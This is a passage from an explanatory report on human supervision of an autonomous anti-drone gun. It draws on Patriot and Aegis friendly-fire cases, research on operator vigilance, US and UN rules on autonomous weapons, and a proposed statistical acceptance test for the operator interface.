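| Operator presses the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| Command reaches the gun and takes effect | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 8 s | 13 s |

An operator who was already watching the object has two seconds to spare, while one who was checking something else is three seconds late, and neither has time to call the hospital and ask about the helicopter.

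Even the first column is optimistic, because 8 seconds is an average. If an attentive operator's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about 16% of vetoes will take longer than 10 seconds. Testers should report the share of vetoes that arrive in time as well as the average.

A faster link could save at most one second here, so designers can save more time by helping the operator. A distinctive sound for "about to fire" speeds up noticing, and a camera picture already zoomed in on the object speeds up understanding. The commander can shorten the decision with a rule such as "if in doubt, hold fire". The on-screen countdown should end half a second before the shot, the last moment when a press still works. After the press, the screen should show that the gun has stopped only when the gun confirms it, because a button can light up even if the gun hasn't stopped.

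### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, but nobody can abort a shell fired from the depot gun.

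The choice between approval and veto determines which mistake results when an operator doesn't respond in time. Suppose the depot's operator responds too late to one object in five and judges all the others correctly. The table compares a raid, in which 90 of 100 "drone" labels are right, with a quiet season, in which only 16 of 100 are.

| | Approval: drones that get through | Veto: wrong objects the gun fires on |
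|---|---|---|
| Raid | 18 | 2 |
| Quiet season | about 3 | about 17 |

A commander who kept the gun in veto mode all season would accept many wrong shots to stop a few more drones. It makes more sense to require approval on ordinary nights and switch to veto mode when a raid begins. The most useful line on the screen might then be "If you do nothing, the gun fires in 9 seconds" or "If you do nothing, the gun holds fire".

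If the link fails, a gun that needs approval to fire holds fire. For a gun in veto mode, somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should keep firing or stop. An enemy who jams the link can remove the supervision if the gun keeps firing, or switch off the depot's defence if it stops. A buried cable would avoid much of this problem for a fixed gun, but drones cannot trail a cable over long distances as easily. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, quote the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen if communications fail.

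A slow link can be more dangerous than a dead one because the screen still looks normal. With a three-second delay in each direction, the attentive operator's total time rises from 8 to 13 seconds, and the veto arrives too late. The gun should measure the delay and stop relying on vetoes once they can't arrive in time.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, uses a fictional story to argue against relying on approval. An American destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with its Aegis system set to wait for permission before firing. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit the ship. The point about time is fair, since none of the time budgets above fits into five seconds. But the alarm in the story is correct, and if the system had instead mistaken an airliner for a missile, the same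 delay would have saved the passengers.

The US military faced this trade-off in Iraq in 2003. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get authorisation when a ballistic missile is coming in, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

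### Two friendly jets

The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, rated the missile defence a substantial success but thought the crews' largely automatic way of operating Patriot was a poor match for this war. It suited heavy missile attacks, but these crews faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The depot's quiet season presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

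On 22 March a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, got no reply and fired in self-defence. They hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes of the accident. The Tornado's normal descent met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were based on such missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach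 headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but covered little about recognising false alarms.

The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The longer figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The board also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. A display showing how long the crew could safely wait might have saved the jet. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence.

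After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot took for a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, but its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

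The tactical director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A control labelled "ready: will fire at once" might have prevented the shot.

Official investigators blamed the soldiers more than Hawley does. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the inquiry, notes that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley sees hindsight bias in this and argues that the crews did what they were trained to do. Both accounts could be true, because soldiers can break a written procedure while following habits their unit has rewarded.

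### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

The crew of the Vincennes believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards their ship, although the ship's sensors had correctly recorded an airliner climbing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which explains how the airliner may have been mistaken for an F-14. Soon after it took off, an operator picked up a military transponder code and announced an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the operator had to move the equipment's listening range by hand to follow the selected aircraft.

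Crowe could not explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, attributes them to a mix-up of track numbers. The captain's ship first gave the airliner track number 4474. The computer later switched the airliner to 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he was told about the jet's descent. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, treats this mix-up as one possible explanation.

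How much the altitude reports mattered is unclear. Crowe put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, and doubted that the report was decisive. The captain had less than five minutes to deal with the aircraft while his ship was also fighting small boats. Crowe still recommended that the large shared screen show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that Aegis separate crucial information from the rest.

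The captain of the frigate USS Sides correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes's better radar gave its crew a better picture. A clearer display on the Vincennes would not have led him to share his judgment.

A similar ship, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, made a similar error on 22 December 2024, when it fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one missile hit, forcing the crew to eject, and the other missed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts, although several pieces of data should have marked them as friendly. Investigators found that the captain had low situation awareness and, according to Breaking Defense (2025), criticised the crew for relying too much on the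 ship's technology and failing to voice concerns.

The captains of both cruisers decided to fire, so requiring a person's approval was no protection once that person held the wrong picture. The older cases show how causes of different kinds combined:

| | Interface | Training | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A missile symbol based on very broad criteria | React fast and trust the system | Self-defence rules that allowed the shot, and a flight route that ignored the batteries |
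| F/A-18 | A false track, and two settings that together meant "fire" | Routine drills | Launchers on standby while automatic mode stayed on |
| Vincennes | No altitude trend on the large screen, and a reused track number | Poor discipline on the crew's voice circuits | No firm requirement to confirm an important report before the captain acted on it |

Neither Patriot nor Aegis was a learned system. People had written Patriot's criteria, so the British board could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. After a similar accident with the depot gun, investigators would have to use tests to work out why it had labelled a helicopter a drone.

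The lessons about modes, voice reports and missing communications apply directly to weapons that learned their behaviour, because they do not depend on how the software works. So does the lesson from a failure that Hawley describes. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never included this information.

### Why attention fades

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. So vigilance can decline within an hour, even when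 watching is the only task.

Operators also find it hard to monitor a machine that nearly always works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, an automatic system monitored the engines while people did other flight tasks and watched for engine failures the system missed. They caught about 82% of these failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant and so gave them less reason to keep checking.

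Endsley calls the wider problem the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation is, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure and take over. In an invented example, the depot gun makes 50 errors in 1,000 labels and the operator catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. The developer then cuts the errors to 10, but the operator sees so few that he catches only 20%, and eight get through. The gun makes 80% fewer errors, but the depot has only 20% fewer accidents. The better gun is still safer, but a commander who multiplied its new error rate by the operator's old miss rate would expect two accidents instead of eight.

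Short trials also probably overstate how many errors an operator would catch on duty. Testers usually include many errors so that they have enough to count, and an operator who sees one every few minutes keeps looking for the next. On duty, months might pass between errors, and the same operator may watch less closely.

### Keeping the operator involved

One remedy is to give the operator useful work between alarms. At the depot, they could update the flight list and judge each object from the camera picture before the gun's label appears. *Autonomous Horizons*, a presentation by Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, shows why separate judgements can help, using the example of a person who is right 90% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time. If the person works only from what the machine passes on, both have to be right, which happens about 77% of the time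 (0.90 × 0.85). If they judge separately and one correct judgement is enough, they fail only when both are wrong, so they succeed more than 98% of the time (1 − 0.10 × 0.15).

The second figure assumes that the person and the classifier make independent errors and that somebody can tell which is right when they disagree, which nobody at the depot can do in the middle of an attack. The commander could let the gun fire only when both judge the object to be a drone. By the same arithmetic, the gun would then fire on 1.5% of helicopters but also hold fire on nearly a quarter of real drones. Fog could make the result worse, because it might mislead the person and the classifier at the same time.

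Another remedy is to plant errors for the operator to catch. Airport security systems add pictures of imaginary weapons to X-ray images so that screeners regularly have something to find. The depot's software could show a practice helicopter labelled "drone" and record whether the operator vetoes it. This would keep the operator looking and give the commander a current measure of how often the operator catches errors. But the operator might dismiss a real helicopter as a test, so every practice object has to require the same response as a real one. Engineers also have to ensure that a practice object can never make the gun fire.

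Prompts are less promising. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, describes an experiment in which 17 military aviators worked on several simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand four of the tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. Each 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a task score about one point higher, but greater use did not reduce the workload the aviators reported. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it.

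The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. If the same is true at the depot, operators are most likely to follow a prompt to approve a target when they have least time to check it. The aviators also relied on automation more when they chose to switch it on than when they followed a prompt. Ranes and colleagues therefore recommend designs that support the operator's own choices, with prompts that take workload into account. Their experiment was small, and its main results concern how much people used the automation, not how well they caught its errors.

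Some designers would let the level of autonomy change with events. Barnes and colleagues distinguish adaptive systems, which take over functions when the operator is overloaded, from adjustable ones, which let the operator change the level. In an adaptive system, people agree before the mission when the operator will have the final decision and when the system will. Barnes and colleagues also describe a compromise for missile defence in which the operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it acts automatically.

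Shifting autonomy suits the depot in principle, because quiet nights and raids call for different modes, but the difficulty lies in changing between them. Zacharias cites research in which switching on automation during busy periods increased workload. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed work on autonomous ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The F/A-18 shootdown involved such a handover, in which one order moved the weapon from standby to automatic fire. The depot should therefore have only two modes, and each change should require a clear order, a sound and a spoken confirmation.

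### Training the crew

None of these remedies helps an operator who cannot tell when the weapon might be wrong. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew may have the legal power to stop the weapon, but they will use it only if they can recognise a wrong target.

Patriot crews practised the wrong things before the 2003 war. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and judged crews by how well they carried out routine drills. A crew judged this way could pass every inspection without having to disagree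 with the computer.

After the shootdowns, the Army taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications and began to add a larger command post to give them a better picture of the airspace. But when it tested the post and new software in simulated battles in 2006, crews again shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley's team had watched the crews train beforehand and seen them complete the planned exercises without reaching the required standard. In 2017, Hawley still thought that training was too short and that soldiers left these jobs before they became proficient.

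Hawley recommends hands-on practice with "tough cases", so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. For the depot, this means sessions in which the gun makes plausible mistakes while the radio is down and the flight list is late. The operator should sometimes have to let the gun fire, because a crew that vetoes everything would also fail in a raid. Hawley supports high levels of automation against large missile attacks, when too much human intervention could leave the system unable to cope.

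He still considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system. This is one reason some people would rather certify a weapon thoroughly than rely on someone to watch it. His evidence comes from one weapon, and he was not a neutral observer, since he had been warning the Army about it since 1992. But the official inquiries and the 2006 test support his account of the training.

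### One operator, many weapons

Armies hope that one person will be able to supervise many weapons. Robotics researchers estimate the maximum number, known as the fan-out, from two times. Neglect time is how long a unit can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can be left alone for 105 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can attend to seven others for 15 seconds each, so one operator can handle 105/15 + 1 = 8 drones.

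This works only if the drones need attention one after another. Barnes and colleagues point out that such estimates are useful when the schedule is predictable, which it usually isn't in combat. Suppose eight weapons each open a ten-second veto window at random moments, on average once every two minutes. Two windows overlap if they start less than ten seconds apart, so each window overlaps with any that start within the ten seconds before or after its own start. In those 20 seconds, the other seven weapons will open an average of 7 × 20/120, or about 1.17, windows. The chance that they open none is e^(−1.17), or 31%, so about 69% of windows overlap with another. An operator who needs eight seconds for each veto will then often miss one.

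In a raid, drones arrive together and the overlaps become more frequent. The neglect time also shrinks, because a weapon surrounded by possible targets needs attention sooner. If it fell from 105 seconds to 15, the fan-out would drop from eight weapons per operator to two. A ministry that chose its crew size from a quiet exercise would have too few operators during a raid.

Barnes and colleagues describe reducing the operator's load by putting another program between the operator and the units. It monitors the units and suggests changes of plan, so the operator deals with one program instead of many machines. The operator makes fewer decisions but must also catch such a program's errors, like the wrong route changes in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments.

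The best-known field test of larger groups was OFFSET, a DARPA programme for swarms of small air and ground robots in cities. At its final exercise in 2021, one commander supervised more than 100 robots from a virtual-reality interface. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. The estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

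The result is impressive for directing a swarm, but it does not show that one person can check each target. The exercise did not use live weapons, and the commander gave orders to groups of robots. If each of 100 weapons proposed one target and each check took eight seconds, the operator would need more than 13 minutes to check them all. Overload lasting a few minutes might delay a search, but it would far outlast a ten-second veto window.

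The operator of an armed swarm would therefore have to supervise by area and group. One button could stop every weapon, but an operator who doubted one weapon's target might hesitate to press it if the other 99 were defending the depot. The interface should also accept narrower orders, such as "hold fire east of the road", and show which weapons have confirmed them and which have not replied.

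## What rules require of the interface and how to test it

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon's interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The weapon itself must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also complete an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

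Yu (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported on 27 September in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the Pentagon had not yet released the update ordered in June. The 2023 wording was therefore still in force then, but anyone writing it into a contract should confirm that it still applies.

Senior officials have to review most kinds of autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops or fields them, but the depot gun would probably be exempt. The directive exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed site against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The interface clauses would still apply to the gun, but without the senior review, it would be largely up to the testers to check that the gun meets them.

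### The UN report

No treaty contains comparable clauses. The UN's group of governmental experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the working definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded shortly before the adoption that what matters is what a system can do. The depot gun might therefore fall under the definition even on nights when it waits for approval.

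Sari points out that, read literally, the definition could cover separate sensors that are merely able to contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to legally review those too. This would be sensible for the depot, since a radar fault affects what the operator sees on screen just as a gun fault does.

The GGE on LAWS changed its wording on human involvement from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December 2025 draft to "human judgement and control" in the June 2026 draft, and then to "control and human judgement" in the final report. The final order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, this was among the most contested points of the session, and Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the older order. Turkey stated for the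 record that the new phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of use.

The magazine compared the final report with the June draft and found that other provisions had been removed entirely. One required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works. Others banned the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, limited the number of engagements, and allowed only a human to change the weapon's mission parameters. Some version of the last provision may have survived, because Turkey's statement mentions a paragraph 36(d) in connection with mission parameters that a human has authorised.

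One surviving requirement bears directly on the interface. According to a later United Nations transcript, the chair said when he presented the report that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Turkey added that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for a learning system, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify the terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently". A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing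 the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. This definition is clear enough to write a test for, so the objection that the terms were unclear was a better reason to define them than to delete them.

On the ban, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Israel is right that surprises in battle do not make an attack unlawful, but a commander who has no idea what a weapon will do has no basis for a reasonable assessment.

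Yu, relying on anonymous sources, attributes the deletions mainly to American and Russian diplomats in the last 15 hours of talks. Yu also notes that some of the deleted clauses resemble provisions of the Pentagon's own directive.

### The Red Cross position and the November conference

In August the ICRC had urged states to keep both the ban and the clause on predictability. It wanted weapons to be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and their identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

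The ban on unpredictable weapons concerns their effects in an attack. A black-box weapon could in principle satisfy it if tests under the planned conditions showed what the weapon would do and the commander could keep its effects within lawful limits. The clause on explainability would have been harder for such a weapon to meet.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. However, the conference works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST's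 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

The depot's commander must therefore follow the existing law of armed conflict and national rules, neither of which sets a minimum test score for an operator interface.

### Clauses that a weapon could fail

A clause is useful to a tester only if a test result could show that a system violates it. The American clauses vary widely by that standard, and the international ones are mostly vague.

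| Requirement | A result that would fail it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Trained operators follow the procedure and the gun keeps firing | How quickly it has to stop |
| Directive: feedback on status | The screen shows "holding fire" while the gun's log shows automatic fire | Whether "status" includes how reliable a label is |
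| Directive: attacks within the intended time and area | The gun fires outside its sector | Little |
| Directive: "readily understandable" | Operators cannot predict what the gun will do | Which predictions, and how many they must get right |
| Directive: "appropriate levels" of judgement | None | Nearly everything |
| UN report: people can understand use and anticipated effects | Commanders' estimates are far from the results of trials | Who has to understand, and how well |
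| UN report: "control and human judgement" | None without a further definition | Whose control, and when |
| Red Cross: effects that people can anticipate and limit | Effects in trials fall outside the predicted range | How wide a range the law tolerates |

The clauses on switches and status are the easiest to test, but an interface can meet both and still give its operator no way to tell a helicopter from a drone. The requirement that it be "readily understandable" comes closer to what the commander needs, but a contractor could satisfy the current wording with a questionnaire in which operators rate the screen as clear.

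Pakistan proposed a definition in 2025 that would make the UN phrase easier to test. Under this definition, human judgement covers whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether people have taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on those judgements, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. A tester could give a commander ten situations, ask the three questions about each, and check whether the interface lets the commander act on the answers.

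### Where human judgement belongs

Anyone designing a test also has to decide whose judgement to test. In 2025 the chair of the UN group asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control beforehand. States never agreed on an answer to his questions, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* gives in full.

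Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, would put most of the effort into approving a weapon before it is used. In *The Human Role in Autonomous Weapon Design and Deployment* (2021), she argues for "meaningful human certification" in place of "meaningful human control". People often make poor targeting decisions under time pressure, and a veto button does not improve their judgement. She wants rigorous testing to show that a weapon can do a task at least as well as people before anyone relies on it.

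The record of tired and overtrusting operators supports her. The main difficulty is that a certificate covers only the software version and conditions that the testers tried. If nobody supervises the weapon, a gap in the testing may go unnoticed until a helicopter is wrecked.

A US Army War College monograph of January 2026 argues for defining human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than by what an operator can do after activation. This fits how armed forces work, because officers choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, and staff check the intelligence, often hours before a weapon leaves the ground. It also fits weapons that fly through jamming, where no operator could intervene. A test based only on what an operator can do after activation would not distinguish a carefully planned attack on a warship at sea from a careless one on a city.

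But nearly any attack would meet a definition this broad, because somebody exercises judgement at some stage, as somebody did in launching the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Unless the definition states which decisions people must make, and on what information, an army could claim to comply by citing a long series of meetings, even if nobody in them considered the medical helicopter.

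Others want people to supervise the weapon while it is in use. Yu describes a deleted UN clause that would have required human review before an attack on targets that AI had selected. The best legal argument for supervision comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and only somebody who is watching can notice that. The objection is that supervision often fails in practice, as it did with Patriot, and that nominal supervision makes everyone else less careful. The operator may also take the blame for a mistake that no one could have caught in ten seconds.

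Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. All three approaches need the certifier, the planning staff or the operator to have that understanding. The approaches also depend on facts that tests can establish. If operators catch hardly any of the gun's errors, their supervision adds almost nothing, and the gun has to be good enough without it. Judgement earlier in the process has failed, no matter how many officers took part, if commanders approve missions in conditions where the gun has never worked.

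### An acceptance test

No state appears to have published an official test of whether an interface lets people judge a learned weapon well enough. The test below combines methods from the experiments on displays, confidence scores and supervision, with the numbers worked out for the depot.

The natural time to test the interface is before purchase, because a failed test is much easier to explain away once a ministry has paid for the weapons. Procurement is also when states specify the requirements for human–machine interaction and carry out legal reviews and assurance, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI pointed out at a March 2026 side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

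Before the test, the ministry should write down the software version, the conditions of use and the pass marks, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The soldiers who will operate the gun should take the test after their normal training, with some sessions at the end of a night shift. An independent team should build the scenarios and keep them secret from the operators and the developer.

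The team then assigns operators at random to two groups. One uses the full display, with reasons, confidence scores and expected results. The other has only a map, the camera picture, the gun's mode and a stop button. Both groups see the same objects. Without the second group, the ministry could not tell whether a good result came from the display, the operators' skill or easy scenarios. The team should also replay every scenario with no operator to find out how many wrong shots the gun would have fired by itself.

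To test whether an operator can predict the gun's behaviour, testers pause a simulation as an object approaches and ask the operator for the chance that the gun will fire. They have to pause it before the display shows the gun's plan, or the operator could read out the answer. They can also ask whether the gun would still fire if the object were flying without lights.

If the gun fires on 90 objects out of 100, counting right answers would reward an operator who always answers "yes". Testers can use the Brier score instead:

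Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the chance the operator stated, and *o* is 1 if the gun fired and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An operator who answers "90%" every time scores 0.09. An operator who answers "95%" whenever the gun goes on to fire and "30%" whenever it does not scores about 0.01. An operator who scores no better in fog than someone who always gives the constant answer has learned nothing useful about the gun in fog.

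**Catching planted faults.** The operator now works at normal speed, and some of what the screen shows is wrong.

| Fault | How the testers plant it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label with low confidence | Replay a recording that the gun really mislabelled | Veto |
| Wrong label with confidence above 95% | Choose the recording from the gun's high-scoring errors | Veto |
| Flight missing from the list | Remove a helicopter from the list and announce it by radio | Veto |
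| Old picture | Delay the video by three seconds | Stop automatic fire |
| Wrong mode | Leave the gun in veto mode after an order for approval mode | Correct the mode |
| No fault | Show a real drone on an unusual path | Let the gun fire |

Testers should separately score errors that the system makes with high confidence, because operators are least likely to question them. If nothing on the screen or radio suggests that the object is a helicopter, nearly every operator will miss the error. Testers should not discard such cases as unfair, because they reveal errors that operators have no chance of catching with the interface.

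Where possible, the faults should be mistakes the gun has actually made, shown with the reasons and scores the system produced, because scripted reasons may make the errors easier to spot. If the team has no record of a certain kind of mistake, it has to look for examples in simulation or by trying to fool the classifier.

At least one session should contain very few faults, because frequent ones would keep operators more alert than they are on duty.

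**Deciding whether to use the gun.** One part of the test is only for commanders, who each receive invented missions with the gun's performance record, the weather and the local flights, then decide whether to use the gun and within what limits. Some missions should be unsuitable, for instance because they take place in snow and the record has no trials in snow. The testers count how many unsuitable missions and how many suitable ones each commander refuses.

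### What to measure and how many trials

The main results are the share of wrong shots that operators veto in time and the share of right shots that they allow. Testers should also report d′, which is calculated from both shares and helps show whether the display improved operators' judgement or only made them more willing to agree with the weapon. A veto that arrives after the shot counts as a failure to veto. Testers should report results separately for each kind of fault and each weather condition. They can also ask operators to rate trust and usability, but those ratings should not count towards a pass.

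Suppose the ministry wants 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of high-confidence errors. By the same calculation as for a clean trial record, 29 planted errors are enough if operators catch every one (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). But this test would fail many good interfaces, so it is better to plant more errors and allow a few misses.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Chance of passing if operators really catch 98% |
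|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |

These figures treat every error as an independent trial. Ten errors shown to one operator provide less information than one error shown to each of ten operators, because a careless person tends to miss several. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of errors each operator sees and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With ten errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 61 errors become about 116, which takes 12 operators. The value of ρ is a guess until a pilot test provides a better one.

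The comparison with the basic screen needs more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting whether the display raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% would take about 79 errors per group, or about 150 after the correction, which means 15 operators in each group. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take about 38 operators per group. These numbers cover one condition, so a ministry that wants separate results for clear nights, rain and fog needs enough errors in each.

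For comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users when testing whether people can use a medical device safely. This is a good way to find confusing buttons. But if each of 15 people faces a fault once and nobody misses it, the true miss rate could still be about 18%, which is far too high for the helicopter.

### Results that should bar use

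Some failures should keep the gun out of service, however good its average test results are. These include firing after a confirmed stop command and showing on the screen that it has stopped when it has not. The developer has to fix the fault, and the team has to repeat the test.

If operators miss too many high-confidence errors, the ministry cannot count their supervision as a safeguard. The gun could then operate only in conditions where it would be safe enough unsupervised. If commanders accept unsuitable missions, the software should block automatic fire on such missions until someone outside the unit has reviewed the decision.

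If operators with the full display allow more wrong shots than those with the basic screen, the depot should use the basic screen, even if the full display raised overall accuracy. If the full display makes no clear difference, it may still be useful for reviewing a mission afterwards, but nobody should cite it as a reason to relax the limits on the gun.

The ministry also needs a minimum for the share of correct shots that operators allow, since vetoing shots at a third of the real drones would leave the fuel tanks exposed.

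A pass mark of 90% may be far too low. Suppose that 150 error-free trials show that the gun would wrongly fire on at most 2% of helicopters, and the acceptance test shows that operators miss at most 10% of such errors. Together, these limits allow wrong shots at up to 0.2% of helicopters, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the gun will make. With 200 helicopter flights a season, that could average 0.4 wrong shots a season, or two in five years.

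No commander should accept that. The ministry could pay for many more trials to try to prove a lower rate, but routing the helicopters elsewhere would be quicker. With ten flights a season instead of 200, the same limits allow one wrong shot in about 50 years. The commander can therefore also use the acceptance test to work out how much of the safety has to come from measures other than the interface.

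### Recording the result

Machine-learning developers already have a format for publishing results of this kind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, unsuitable uses and evaluation data. The card also breaks down the model's performance by condition or group, which is the most useful part for a commander.

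Model cards have two weaknesses here. The developer usually writes the card, and it describes how the model performs by itself, with no operator. For a weapon, the independent test team should write it and add the results for people. With invented figures, part of the depot's card might look like this:

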